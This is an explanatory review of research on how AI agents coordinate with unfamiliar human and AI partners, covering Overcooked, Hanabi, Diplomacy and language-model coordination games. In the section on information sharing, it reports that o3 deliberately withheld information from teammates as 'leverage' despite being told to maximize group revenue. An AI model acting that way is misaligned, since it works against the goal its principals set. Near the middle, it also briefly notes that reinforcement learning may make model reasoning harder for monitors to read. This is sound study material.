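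*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), by Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, uses a two-stage method called fictitious co-play to train an agent without human data. First, 32 agents learn *Overcooked* separately by self-play, each starting from different random numbers, so they can settle on different conventions. The researchers save each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, which gives 96 partners ranging from helpless to expert. In the second stage, a new agent trains with all of them. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

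In a test of the fictitious co-play agent, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of partners and earned ten cents for every dish served. Teams with this agent served more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent that had trained with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, but its advantage over the agent trained with a model of human play was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and in some kitchens people preferred other agents.

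Here too, people's opinions did not match the scores. People preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one from the population, although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups.

An agent that trained without a human partner beat one that had trained with an imitation of people, but the imitation was based on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and trained on half of that material, whereas Carroll and colleagues had collected around 16 games. Human data also played a small part in the winning method, since the researchers used a human model to help choose which agents to test and how many partners to train with.

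Their simulations show which kind of variety mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game by agents trained with different sets of partners.

| Partners in training | With a human model | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
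| Fully trained, half-trained and untrained agents | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| The same, with varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The 32 expert partners in the first row had learned separately, so they should have covered a range of conventions, but an agent that practised only with them did badly with the human model. Adding weaker versions of the same 32 partners more than doubled its score. An agent that practised with only 12 partners, made up of four self-play agents and their earlier versions, scored 8.4. In these kitchens, practice with partners of mixed ability seems to have mattered more than practice with many different expert conventions.

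This fits the failure of Carroll and colleagues' planning program, which expected its partner to move efficiently. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stood still much of the time, which fully trained agents hardly ever do. An agent that has trained only with fully trained partners has never learned what to do when a partner hesitates in its path. Half-trained agents aren't much like people, but they also get in the way, so training with them gives an agent practice with this problem.

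### Partners who want something else

The partners in fictitious co-play vary in skill but all try to maximize the same score, which people don't always do. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Onion soup is more efficient because the tomatoes are further away, and every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to make only onion soup. When a partner started on tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool kept adding onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

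Their solution is to give the training partners tastes of their own. During training, the agent maximizes the ordinary task reward Rₜ while its partner maximizes a hidden reward

R_w = w · φ

where φ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup and w is a random set of weights on these events. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch tomatoes whether or not this is efficient. Yu and colleagues train many such partners, keep the ones that behave most differently from one another and combine them with an equal number of ordinary partners, 36 in all. They also prove that any fixed way of playing is the best response to the agent under some hidden reward. The proof doesn't cover people who change their approach during the game, as people often do.

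The difference was greatest with partners that stuck to their own approach. When paired with a simple program that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent averaged 277.9 points, while agents from three other methods averaged between 15.6 and 23.3.

Yu and colleagues then divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and the new agent ranked clearly highest. When they then played for points, all methods scored about the same in the two simplest kitchens. The new agent did better in the more complex Counter Circuit, and in a kitchen with several recipes and three pots it averaged 382.5 points, against 317 to 324 for the others. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, people who stuck to onions did no better with it than with the fictitious co-play agent (340 and 344 points). The extra variety helped where people had room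 to do something unexpected.

In Coordination Ring, Yu and colleagues report that only their agent made way for a person trying to pass. Their version of the fictitious co-play agent would stand by the pot with a plate and block the route. Strouse and colleagues had found their own fictitious co-play agent unusually good at moving around people, so implementation details can matter as much as the method. Some of the older failures may also reflect weak training. When Yu and colleagues retrained fictitious co-play and tested it with Carroll and colleagues' human model in one position in Asymmetric Advantages, it averaged 282.8 points, compared with a previous best published result of 141.1.

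The experiment also depended on people because someone had to choose which events a partner might care about, and did so with a fair idea of what people in a kitchen might want. The volunteer who insists on tomatoes only loosely fits the idea of a common-payoff game, because this person shares the score but also wants something else.

### Many kitchens and many roads

Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for every kitchen, and they suspected that this was part of the problem. An agent that had to cope with arbitrary kitchens might need more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained each agent with a single partner, as in ordinary self-play, but across an enormous number of automatically generated kitchens, so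 a habit that depended on where a pot stood in one game would be of no use when the pot was somewhere else in the next. They report that these agents worked better with real people than agents from competing methods did, both in scores and in the participants' judgement.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, describes a driving policy trained by self-play on about 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, without any human driving data. The policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks. But the other road users in such benchmarks are recordings of real traffic or fairly simple driving programs, and a recorded driver cannot be confused by the agent, give way to it or lose patience with it. The results therefore show that the policy can drive safely among human-like movements, but not that it can coordinate with a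 person who is reacting to it.

The simulated world also has many driving conventions built in, such as lanes and traffic lights, so the agents do not have to guess which side of the road people use. The robots in the earlier example, which swerve left or right at random, had no such conventions to rely on.

### Missing people, or too few kinds of partner?

In *Overcooked*, agents seem to fail with people mainly because they train with a narrow range of partners and situations. Strouse and colleagues added weaker AI partners to an agent's training, which more than doubled its score when paired with a human model, and the improvement carried over to real people. Yu and colleagues improved on that by adding partners with odd preferences. Neither team trained the agent with a person or a human model. These changes should not have helped nearly so much if the absence of people were enough to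 cause the failure.

Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in *OvercookedV2* (2025). When they added to self-play the kinds of situations an agent might face with an unfamiliar partner, separately trained agents could coordinate in the original game. They conclude that the failures there came largely from unfamiliar situations and that the original *Overcooked* is a poor test of whether strangers can coordinate. Results from the game are therefore weaker evidence for or against an agent's ability to cooperate with people, since it may fail with a person only because the situation is unfamiliar, or succeed without having to work out what the person meant.

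They therefore built a harder version in which players have different information and chance plays a part. Broad experience of the game was no longer enough, and none of the methods they tested succeeded when partners had to work out a shared signal during the game. The partners in these tests were AI agents, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. It does show that varied training can solve the easier problem without solving the harder one.

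The finesse in Hanabi, in which a hint about one card is a request to play another, is an example of the harder problem. An agent could practise with thousands of AI partners and never learn this convention unless some of them happened to use it. Even then, it could not know at the first hint whether a human partner used it too. Wider practice prepares an agent for more kinds of partner, but to learn which arbitrary convention a particular group of people has adopted, it needs some information about them, either beforehand or from watching them play.

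Training without people is therefore a serious handicap mainly when success depends on an arbitrary convention and the partners have no time to work one out. In many other tasks, the agent only needs to have trained with partners who are slow, stubborn or prefer certain ingredients. The third step of the argument against cooperation by default, that agents settle on conventions which people need not share, holds best for agents trained with a narrow range of partners. Whether such agents are the default depends on how developers train their systems, and pure self-play in one small kitchen is an extreme choice.

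## Does training on human data solve the problem?

Agents can learn human conventions by training on records of how people behave. This works well when the records are plentiful, but later training can undo much of the benefit.

### Diplomacy with and without human games

The clearest comparison comes from *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, all players write orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit, including another player's, but support works only if it exactly matches the other unit's order. Only one player can win, yet hardly anyone gets far without allies. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to offer and accept alliances through their orders.

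*Diplomacy* is a mixed-motive game, unlike *Hanabi* or *Overcooked*. Allies still face a coordination problem, because two players who want to attack a third must agree on who attacks and who gives support.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone, without any human games. They first tested it in a two-player version, in which France fights Austria on the full game's map. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither can benefit from an alliance. In 26 games against top players of this version, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side.

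DORA was also trained for the seven-player game, in which the players' scores add up to 100 percent, so a player who does as well as everyone else averages a seventh, or 14.3 percent. Among six copies of SearchBot, a program that learned from human games, DORA averaged 11.0 percent. A single SearchBot among six copies of DORA averaged 1.1 percent. DORA had evidently learned a strong way of playing, but one that worked best among others who played the same way. Even two DORA agents from separate training runs each averaged only between 3 and 8 percent among six copies of the other.

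The mismatch mattered less against weaker opponents. DORA averaged 22.8 percent against six copies of DipNet, which only imitates people. But SearchBot averaged 49.4 percent against the same opponents, so DORA's skill apparently made up for only part of its unfamiliarity with human play.

### Penalising an agent for straying from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from human habits. Each player i maximizes

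ũᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected reward, πᵢ its own policy and π₋ᵢ the policies of the others. The "anchor policy" τᵢ is a program trained to imitate human moves. The penalty depends on the distance between the two policies,

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

which is 0 if the agent chooses every action a exactly as often as the imitation of people does. It becomes large if the agent often makes moves that people hardly ever make.

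The weight λ trades reward against likeness to people. At λ = 0 only the reward counts. At a very high λ, the agent becomes a plain imitation of people, including their mistakes. For a single decision in which each action has a known value Q(a), the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose that people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, and that B is worth 0.1 more than A. With λ = 1, the agent chooses B 11 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it chooses B 23 percent of the time, and with λ = 0.01, it almost always chooses B.

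If two moves are worth the same, any λ above 0 makes the agent choose each as often as people do. Arbitrary conventions require this, because plain self-play picks one of several equally good conventions by chance, whereas even a tiny penalty steers the agent towards the human one. If the AI convention is slightly more efficient than the human one, a small λ is no longer enough, because the agent gains by abandoning human practice.

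In training, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the players random values of λ, so the agent learned among players whose style ranged from quite human to nearly optimal. In actual games, the agent used a low λ for its own moves while still modelling the other players as more human. They called the agent Diplodocus and trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low. Diplodocus-Low used a much smaller λ for some of its training players.

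They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, had trained with a fixed imitation of people, much like the agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a human model.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score among six people |
|---|---|---|
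| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for straying from human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% |
| BRBot | Practice with a fixed imitation of people | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament results are too imprecise to rank the first three agents reliably. But the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is too large to be explained by chance. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd.

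Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent had played. One thought DORA's offers of support were pretty good, but that it misjudged what people were likely to do and failed to allow for vindictiveness. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but their ratings of Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate ranged from low to very strong. A high score in a mixed-motive game can come from good alliances or from exploiting other players' mistakes, and the tournament scores do not distinguish between these.

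### How much human data does an agent need?

*Hanabi* removes this ambiguity because both players receive the same score. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena to train an agent with a similar penalty. Each of 56 testers, whose skill varied widely, played one game with this agent, one with an agent that had trained with a simple imitation of people, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The testers did not know who their partner was.

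People also find it hard to play with strangers. Teams with a human expert averaged 14.54 points out of 25, compared with 17.18 for teams with the penalised agent and 16.73 for teams with the simpler agent. With standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, these averages don't establish that either agent was a better partner than the experts, but they don't suggest that either was worse.

The 14 testers who called themselves experts scored higher with a human expert (23.14 points on average) than with the penalised agent (19.29). Hu and colleagues suggest that expert players share a few well-known sets of conventions, and that few of these players use the website that supplied the training games. An agent trained on human data learns the conventions of the people who produced the data, which may differ from those of the person it works with.

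Few developers have hundreds of thousands of records of people doing the task they care about. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a Hanabi benchmark to test how much AI agents can learn from a small set of human games. They had more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, where players follow shared conventions, and released 1,858. They trained models of human players on the full set to serve as test partners, and they keep these models private so that nobody can train agents with them.

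| Agent, two-player game | Human games used in training | Average with the human models |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with an imitation of people, full collection | About 100,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 |
| Practice with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 |
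| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

With the small collection of human games, the best agent that used them did worse than off-belief learning, which used none. With the full collection, the best agent did better than off-belief learning, but its score is probably inflated because it practised with an imitation built from the same games as the test partners. Even with the small collection, agents that practised with an imitation of people did much better than self-play agents.

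The size of the collection also limits which conventions an agent can learn. Fukushima and Puphal found that, in the released games, about 1.1 percent of plays came straight after a colour hint about a different card. With 23 or so plays per game, that makes fewer than 500 examples, spread over many situations. Off-belief learning does not teach this convention either, but an agent can evidently score over 21 points without it.

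Predicting people well also didn't make an agent a good partner. The agent that only imitated the 1,858 games was the best baseline at predicting a person's next move, but by far the worst partner. When a game goes in an unfamiliar direction, an imitator's small error leads to situations even less like those in the data, and three failed plays bring the score to zero. The released games can't have helped much with this, because none ended with fewer than 13 points.

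All these scores come from play with human models. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that their models communicated about as often as people and predicted human moves reasonably well, choosing the same move 63 percent of the time in the two-player game. They call direct play with people the ultimate test, but they had not yet run it.

### Do language models find the same things obvious?

Large language models start with far more human data than any of these agents. Bakhtin and colleagues call language the clearest example of an arbitrary convention, and note that an agent trained from scratch with a free communication channel would almost certainly not arrive at English. A language model has already learned English, and been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, before it works with its first partner.

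That knowledge does not automatically make it a good teammate. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, without training it on *Hanabi*. In the two-player game, it averaged 5.43 points with the human models. Adding a description of the players' conventions to its instructions raised the average to 9.91, but the model still scored zero in at least half of its games. In the three-player game, it averaged over 14 points and beat the other agents tested, which did not include off-belief learning. Each test used only 100 games, and the model is now old.

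Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on a more basic ability, agreeing on a focal point. People and models answered the Amsterdam and Nottingham sets, which have 14 multiple-choice questions each, under three instructions. They were told to "pick" any answer, "guess" what another participant would choose, or "coordinate" by choosing an answer that would match someone else's.

The score is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group give the same answer. If mⱼ of the n members choose option j, this is

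CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Aharon and colleagues multiply the rate of agreement by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1. In their main comparison, the models agreed more than people did when the instruction was to "pick". The advantage shrank when the instructions asked for a guess or for coordination, because people then tried to match. In the Nottingham set, the models had difficulty mostly with questions where culture or personal meaning guides human choices.

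But CI measures agreement within a group. For a model and a person to coordinate, models and people have to favour the same options. If models choose option j with probability pⱼ and people choose it with probability qⱼ, a model and a person match with probability Σ pⱼqⱼ. Suppose there are three options. Models choose the first 80 percent of the time, people choose the second 80 percent of the time, and both groups split their remaining choices evenly between the other two options. Two models then match 66 percent of the time, and so do two people, but a model and a person match only 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they chose at random.

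These numbers are invented, but the models and people in the experiment relied on different cues. The models favoured the middle position in the Nottingham questions, while people used it as only one of several cues. Models from the same family also agreed with one another more than mixed groups did. Models could therefore agree closely with one another but poorly with people, and their agreement would then be more worrying than reassuring.

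When the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models' agreement rose to match or exceed people's in both sets. Asking for the option that would stand out most to humans had little effect. The models seem to have had relevant knowledge that they did not use by default, although their agreement with each other does not show that they chose the answers people would give.

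More reasoning gave no clear benefit and sometimes made agreement worse. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. Reasoning helps little in a matching game unless the player already knows what their partner finds obvious.

The Bargaining Table, in which two players must agree on who gets each disk, is a more direct test because Aharon and colleagues combined the models' choices with choices recorded from university students. With GPT-oss-120B as the partner, the students averaged 32.0 points and the model 28.5. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged about 28.5, but its human partners averaged only 18.8. Telling the smaller model to consider what stands out to people raised the students' average to 26.4 and lowered its own to 24.3. Better knowledge of human focal points can thus raise the person's score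 while lowering the model's, an effect that cannot appear in a game where both players receive the same payoff.

### Language models at a crossing

Focal-point questions allow time to think and require only one answer, whereas two people crossing paths on a street have to adjust to each other from moment to moment. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simple computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. The first to cross gains 50 points, but if they collide, the vehicle loses 100 and the pedestrian loses 150. Each player wants to go first, but settling on an order matters more.

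The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between people. They then replaced one player with a language model at 6,924 moments from these recordings and let it set a speed every half second for two seconds. They used a neural network trained on the human games to estimate how each encounter would end. Three of the five models raised the estimated risk of collision without becoming more likely to cross first. A fourth crossed first more often but also raised the risk. The fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, was safer than the people it replaced but yielded too often.

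These were small, fast models such as Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The other player was also a recording, so if the model did something odd, that player could not brake, speed up or wave it through, as a real person might. Yang and colleagues kept the test to two seconds for this reason, but two seconds is still a long time in an encounter that lasts about six.

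Asking the models to infer the other player's intention before acting did not help much, and telling them to put safety first made them too timid. They did better when the prompt explained how successful pairs behave. In such pairs, it becomes clear early who will go first, one player claims priority while the other yields, and the player in the better position usually gets to cross. With these principles, three models had a lower estimated risk of collision than people and crossed first about as often.

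Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small programs to copy the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested these programs with people. Human–AI pairs scored nearly four times as much in total when the program copied the model given the principles as when it copied the model given only a description of the task. The pairs using the principles-based copy also scored 43 percent more than pairs of people. This is encouraging, but the result comes from fast imitations of a language model in one carefully designed game.

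The researchers also trained agents to imitate the human recordings. When the programs played each other, none of these imitators did as well as the copy that followed the principles. The imitator trained only on the smoothest encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. In *Overcooked*, too, agents benefited from practice with partners who made mistakes.

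### Can later training erode human conventions?

An agent that has learned human conventions may lose them if its later training rewards something else. In Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 study, an agent called DNVI first learned to imitate human Diplomacy players, then improved through self-play with no penalty for departing from human play. As training continued, its moves diverged from those of humans. In a test among various bots, most of them human-like, its average score was 15 percent, compared with 13 percent for DORA and 28 to 29 percent for the two versions of Diplodocus.

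Bakhtin and colleagues had already run into this in their 2021 study. Their agent with a human starting point did best when they stopped training early and never updated the human-based program that suggested its moves during self-play. That agent averaged 36.3 percent in games with six SearchBots. Human data gives an agent a human convention to start from, but nothing in the reward keeps the agent following it during self-play.

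*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats et al., 2017) found the same thing with language. The researchers trained agents on human dialogues about dividing books, hats and balls, then used reinforcement learning to make them better negotiators. When they updated both agents, the dialogue diverged from human language, so they kept one agent fixed and mixed in further training on human dialogues.

Lee, Cho and Kiela studied this drift more systematically in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One agent translated French into English, another translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. Both agents started with ordinary English, but the English between them drifted away from it. Rewarding fluent English that also matched a picture reduced the drift. Rewarding fluency alone would not be enough, because a sentence can be good English and still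 mean one thing to the agents and another to a reader.

Today's language models are much larger, and their developers usually also train them on human ratings, often with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. But many also undergo long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, during which they write out their reasoning. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that further training of this kind could make models' reasoning less useful to people who monitor it.

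This is only indirect evidence about conventions between agents. A model's written reasoning is mostly for its own use, and it can become odd without making the model's messages to others harder to follow. A convention would require a second agent that has learned to read that reasoning. But the two cases share a cause, since a reward that depends only on the final result gives a model no reason to keep the steps intelligible to people. A more direct test would be to train language-model agents together on a long task and check throughout training whether people can still follow their messages and take over from one of them.

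## Do more capable systems coordinate better with partners they have not met?

Most of the agents in the *Overcooked* and *Hanabi* experiments could not read a description of the game, ask a question or think about who their partner might be. Someone who expects cooperation by default can therefore argue that these agents' failures are weak evidence about more capable systems. A capable agent can work out its partner's convention from a few moves, or ask about it if the two can talk. If it can do neither, it can choose an action that works whatever the partner expects. All of this earns reward in a common-payoff game, so an agent that gets better at earning reward should get better at coordinating with partners it has not met. Private conventions would then be a defect of weak learners that disappears as agents become more capable, without anyone working on it.

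Some evidence suggests that more capable systems coordinate better with partners they have not met. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Adrian Hayler, Shashank Reddy Chirra and colleagues had language models play a game in which one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and must indicate it by showing one of their own cards. Sometimes none of those cards resembles the target, so the partner has to reason by elimination. The models scored about as well as people had in an earlier study and used the same kinds of reasoning. Hayler and colleagues also cite a Hanabi benchmark in which stronger language models scored higher when playing with one another. The best averaged around 15 points, with software to help with deductions and a lenient scoring rule, while experienced people score over 20.

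But the optimistic argument requires more than skill at modelling a partner. The agent also has to notice when it and the partner share no convention, and it needs a reason to use that skill. An agent can have some of these without the others.

### Noticing that no convention is shared

The pet game used to illustrate off-belief learning, which Hayler and colleagues call Cat and Dog, is a good test of whether an agent notices that a new partner may not know what its signals mean. Alice can use a lamp, without losing points, to signal to Bob which animal is behind a barrier. They score 10 points if he guesses right and −10 if he guesses wrong. She can instead remove the barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which secures 5 points.

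Suppose Alice uses the lamp and Bob reads it as she intended with probability p. If he always guesses, the pair expects

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers with no convention for the lamp have p = 0.5, far short of that. Bob faces a much lower bar. Once he sees the lamp, his alternative is to quit for 0.5, so guessing pays as soon as he is more than 52.5 percent sure. A slight hunch is enough to make him guess, so Alice can't count on Bob's caution to limit the damage from an unclear signal.

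The researchers told the models how they would be paired and to aim for a high score with other agents. Pairs of different models still averaged well below the safe 5. When Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, it wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the lamp was better and that removing the barrier guaranteed 5. It then used the lamp anyway and called its choice the usual one. Because it had described the problem correctly, a lack of understanding does not fully explain its failure.

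The researchers also prompted each model 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the lamp no matter which animal they saw, which gives Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice they nearly always removed the barrier, and as Bob they quit if they saw only a lamp. But their grasp of this policy may be shallow, because both removed the barrier less often when the researchers changed the lamp's states from on and off to red and blue, which leaves every payoff the same.

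Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made play worse. A model with a stable idea of which meaning is natural can safely use the lamp with a copy and earn 10. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75 percent of the time before it was told its partner was a copy, and about 5 percent of the time afterward. Otherwise, it turned the lamp on for both cats and dogs, as though it shared a convention with its copy, even though it had no convention.

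More reasoning has mixed effects. The table shows how often three newer models removed the barrier as Alice, at different settings for how long they reason before acting.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly, but the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because with longer reasoning it more often made up a convention and assumed its partner would share it.

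Newer releases have not moved in one direction either. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2 did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only by removing the barrier, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the lamp. These results come from one small game, and they are stronger evidence that capability does not reliably bring this kind of caution than that it cannot.

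### Learning from a few moves

The most favorable case for optimism is a game long enough for the partners to learn about each other. Hayler and colleagues built a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, with two levers in place of the animals and a square or a circle as the signal. Revealing the right lever every time guarantees 50 points. The pair can do better by risking a signal in the first round and then keeping whatever meaning the result establishes. They earn 100 if the first guess is right and 80 if it is wrong, or 90 on average, provided they don't both switch meanings after a failure.

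Language models did well at this. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast 95.8, although each played with a copy of itself, which makes the task easier. In 16 percent of GPT-5.2's games and 4 percent of Grok's, the pair still ended with less than the safe total.

The results were much worse when models wrote a program in advance to play the game. The two halves of one program averaged 96 points together, but halves written by different models averaged about 25, half of what they could have scored by always revealing the lever. Developers use language models to write programs that control robots and vehicles, so the system someone eventually meets may lack the model's ability to adapt in conversation.

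Learning from a few moves also requires early failures to do little harm. Two cars approaching each other can't use a first collision to settle on a side, and not every situation has a safe option like removing the barrier. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. Yielding works well with an assertive human driver, but two cars that yield to each other get stuck.

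### A shared set of written principles

As a remedy, the researchers propose that independent developers all add the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to their models' instructions. The hand-written version has the model reject any action that relies on a signal whose meaning could be swapped for an equivalent one, or on roles that the partners could exchange. An automated search produced a shorter version, which favours actions that would still be reasonable under several interpretations by the partner.

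The hand-written text worked perfectly in a small test on Cat and Dog, where four models, paired in every combination for five games each, scored exactly 5 every time. Giving the models worked examples from other games instead was much less reliable. The hand-written text reduced serious coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

It also made the models too cautious. In the ten-round game, both now revealed the lever nearly every time and scored 50, losing the 30 to 45 extra points they had earned by learning from each other. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. One player has to go first, but the text discourages roles that could be reversed. Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent as each player waited for the other.

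This remedy has a further weakness with human partners. Removing the barrier helps any Bob, including one who has never heard of the principles. But a rule against signals that could have meant something else would also exclude most conventions that people share, such as red for "stop", because those are arbitrary too. An agent working with people needs to know which arbitrary conventions its partner already follows, and a general rule against arbitrariness cannot provide that knowledge.

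### A reason to help

An agent may understand its partner perfectly and still not help it. Yadav and colleagues tested this with groups of ten agents, all running on the same model. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send any number of pieces without penalty, and the sender keeps a copy.

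The researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it completes itself. The instruction gives agents a reason to send information, but their own revenue is the same whether or not they send it. Yadav and colleagues call a refusal to help in this setting a failure of cooperation. In the terms used here, it is a borderline case, because the agents share a stated goal and helping takes nothing from anyone.

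To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system issues all the requests, the agents mainly have to answer them, so a low score suggests that they withhold information. When the system answers every request, the agents only have to ask for the right information and submit finished tasks, so a low score suggests incompetence. The figures show tasks completed as a share of what a simple perfect strategy achieves.

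| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

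OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini when the agents did everything themselves. When answers were automated, o3 came close to perfect play, so it could evidently handle the rest of the job. Its private notes also suggest that it withheld information deliberately. In 39 percent of them, it wrote about holding information back or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. Adding a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output.

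The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Without automation, it answered 95 percent of requests, so it was hardly refusing to help. With requests automated, it still answered 77 percent, but it submitted only 61 percent of the tasks it could have finished, compared with 95 percent before. The volume of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. The diagnosis doesn't fully fit GPT-5-mini either. It gained more from step-by-step instructions (99 percent) than from the bonus (75 percent), so part of its trouble may have been a failure to infer what the general instruction required.

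Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general capability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating, and its score in the game (r = 0.16). But they tested only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive (roughly −0.6 to 0.8), and the result doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. The results for o3 do show that a capable model can fail to help even when it would lose nothing by doing so, and that a small change in incentives can correct much of this failure. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

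### Working together over a long task

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much richer test called ALEM. Three agents explore a hostile world where they mine, trade, craft tools and fight. Some targets require two or three agents to act on the same spot at the same moment. Others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time. The benchmark scores coordinated achievements separately from ordinary ones, each as a percentage of the maximum.

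In the hardest setting, a team of three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8 percent on ordinary tasks and 17.5 percent on coordinated ones. GPT-5.4 scored nearly as high on ordinary tasks, at 11.8 percent, but only 4.2 percent on coordinated ones. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, scored half as high as GPT-5.4 on ordinary tasks but more than twice as high on coordinated ones.

Tessera and colleagues stress this separation, and GPT-5.4 is a striking example of it, but it is an exception. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores on the hardest setting is about 0.67, so models that were better at the game generally coordinated better too. This is only weak support for the optimistic argument. An agent has to survive and gather resources before it can coordinate on anything, so we should expect the scores to be correlated even if skill at the game does nothing for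 coordination itself.

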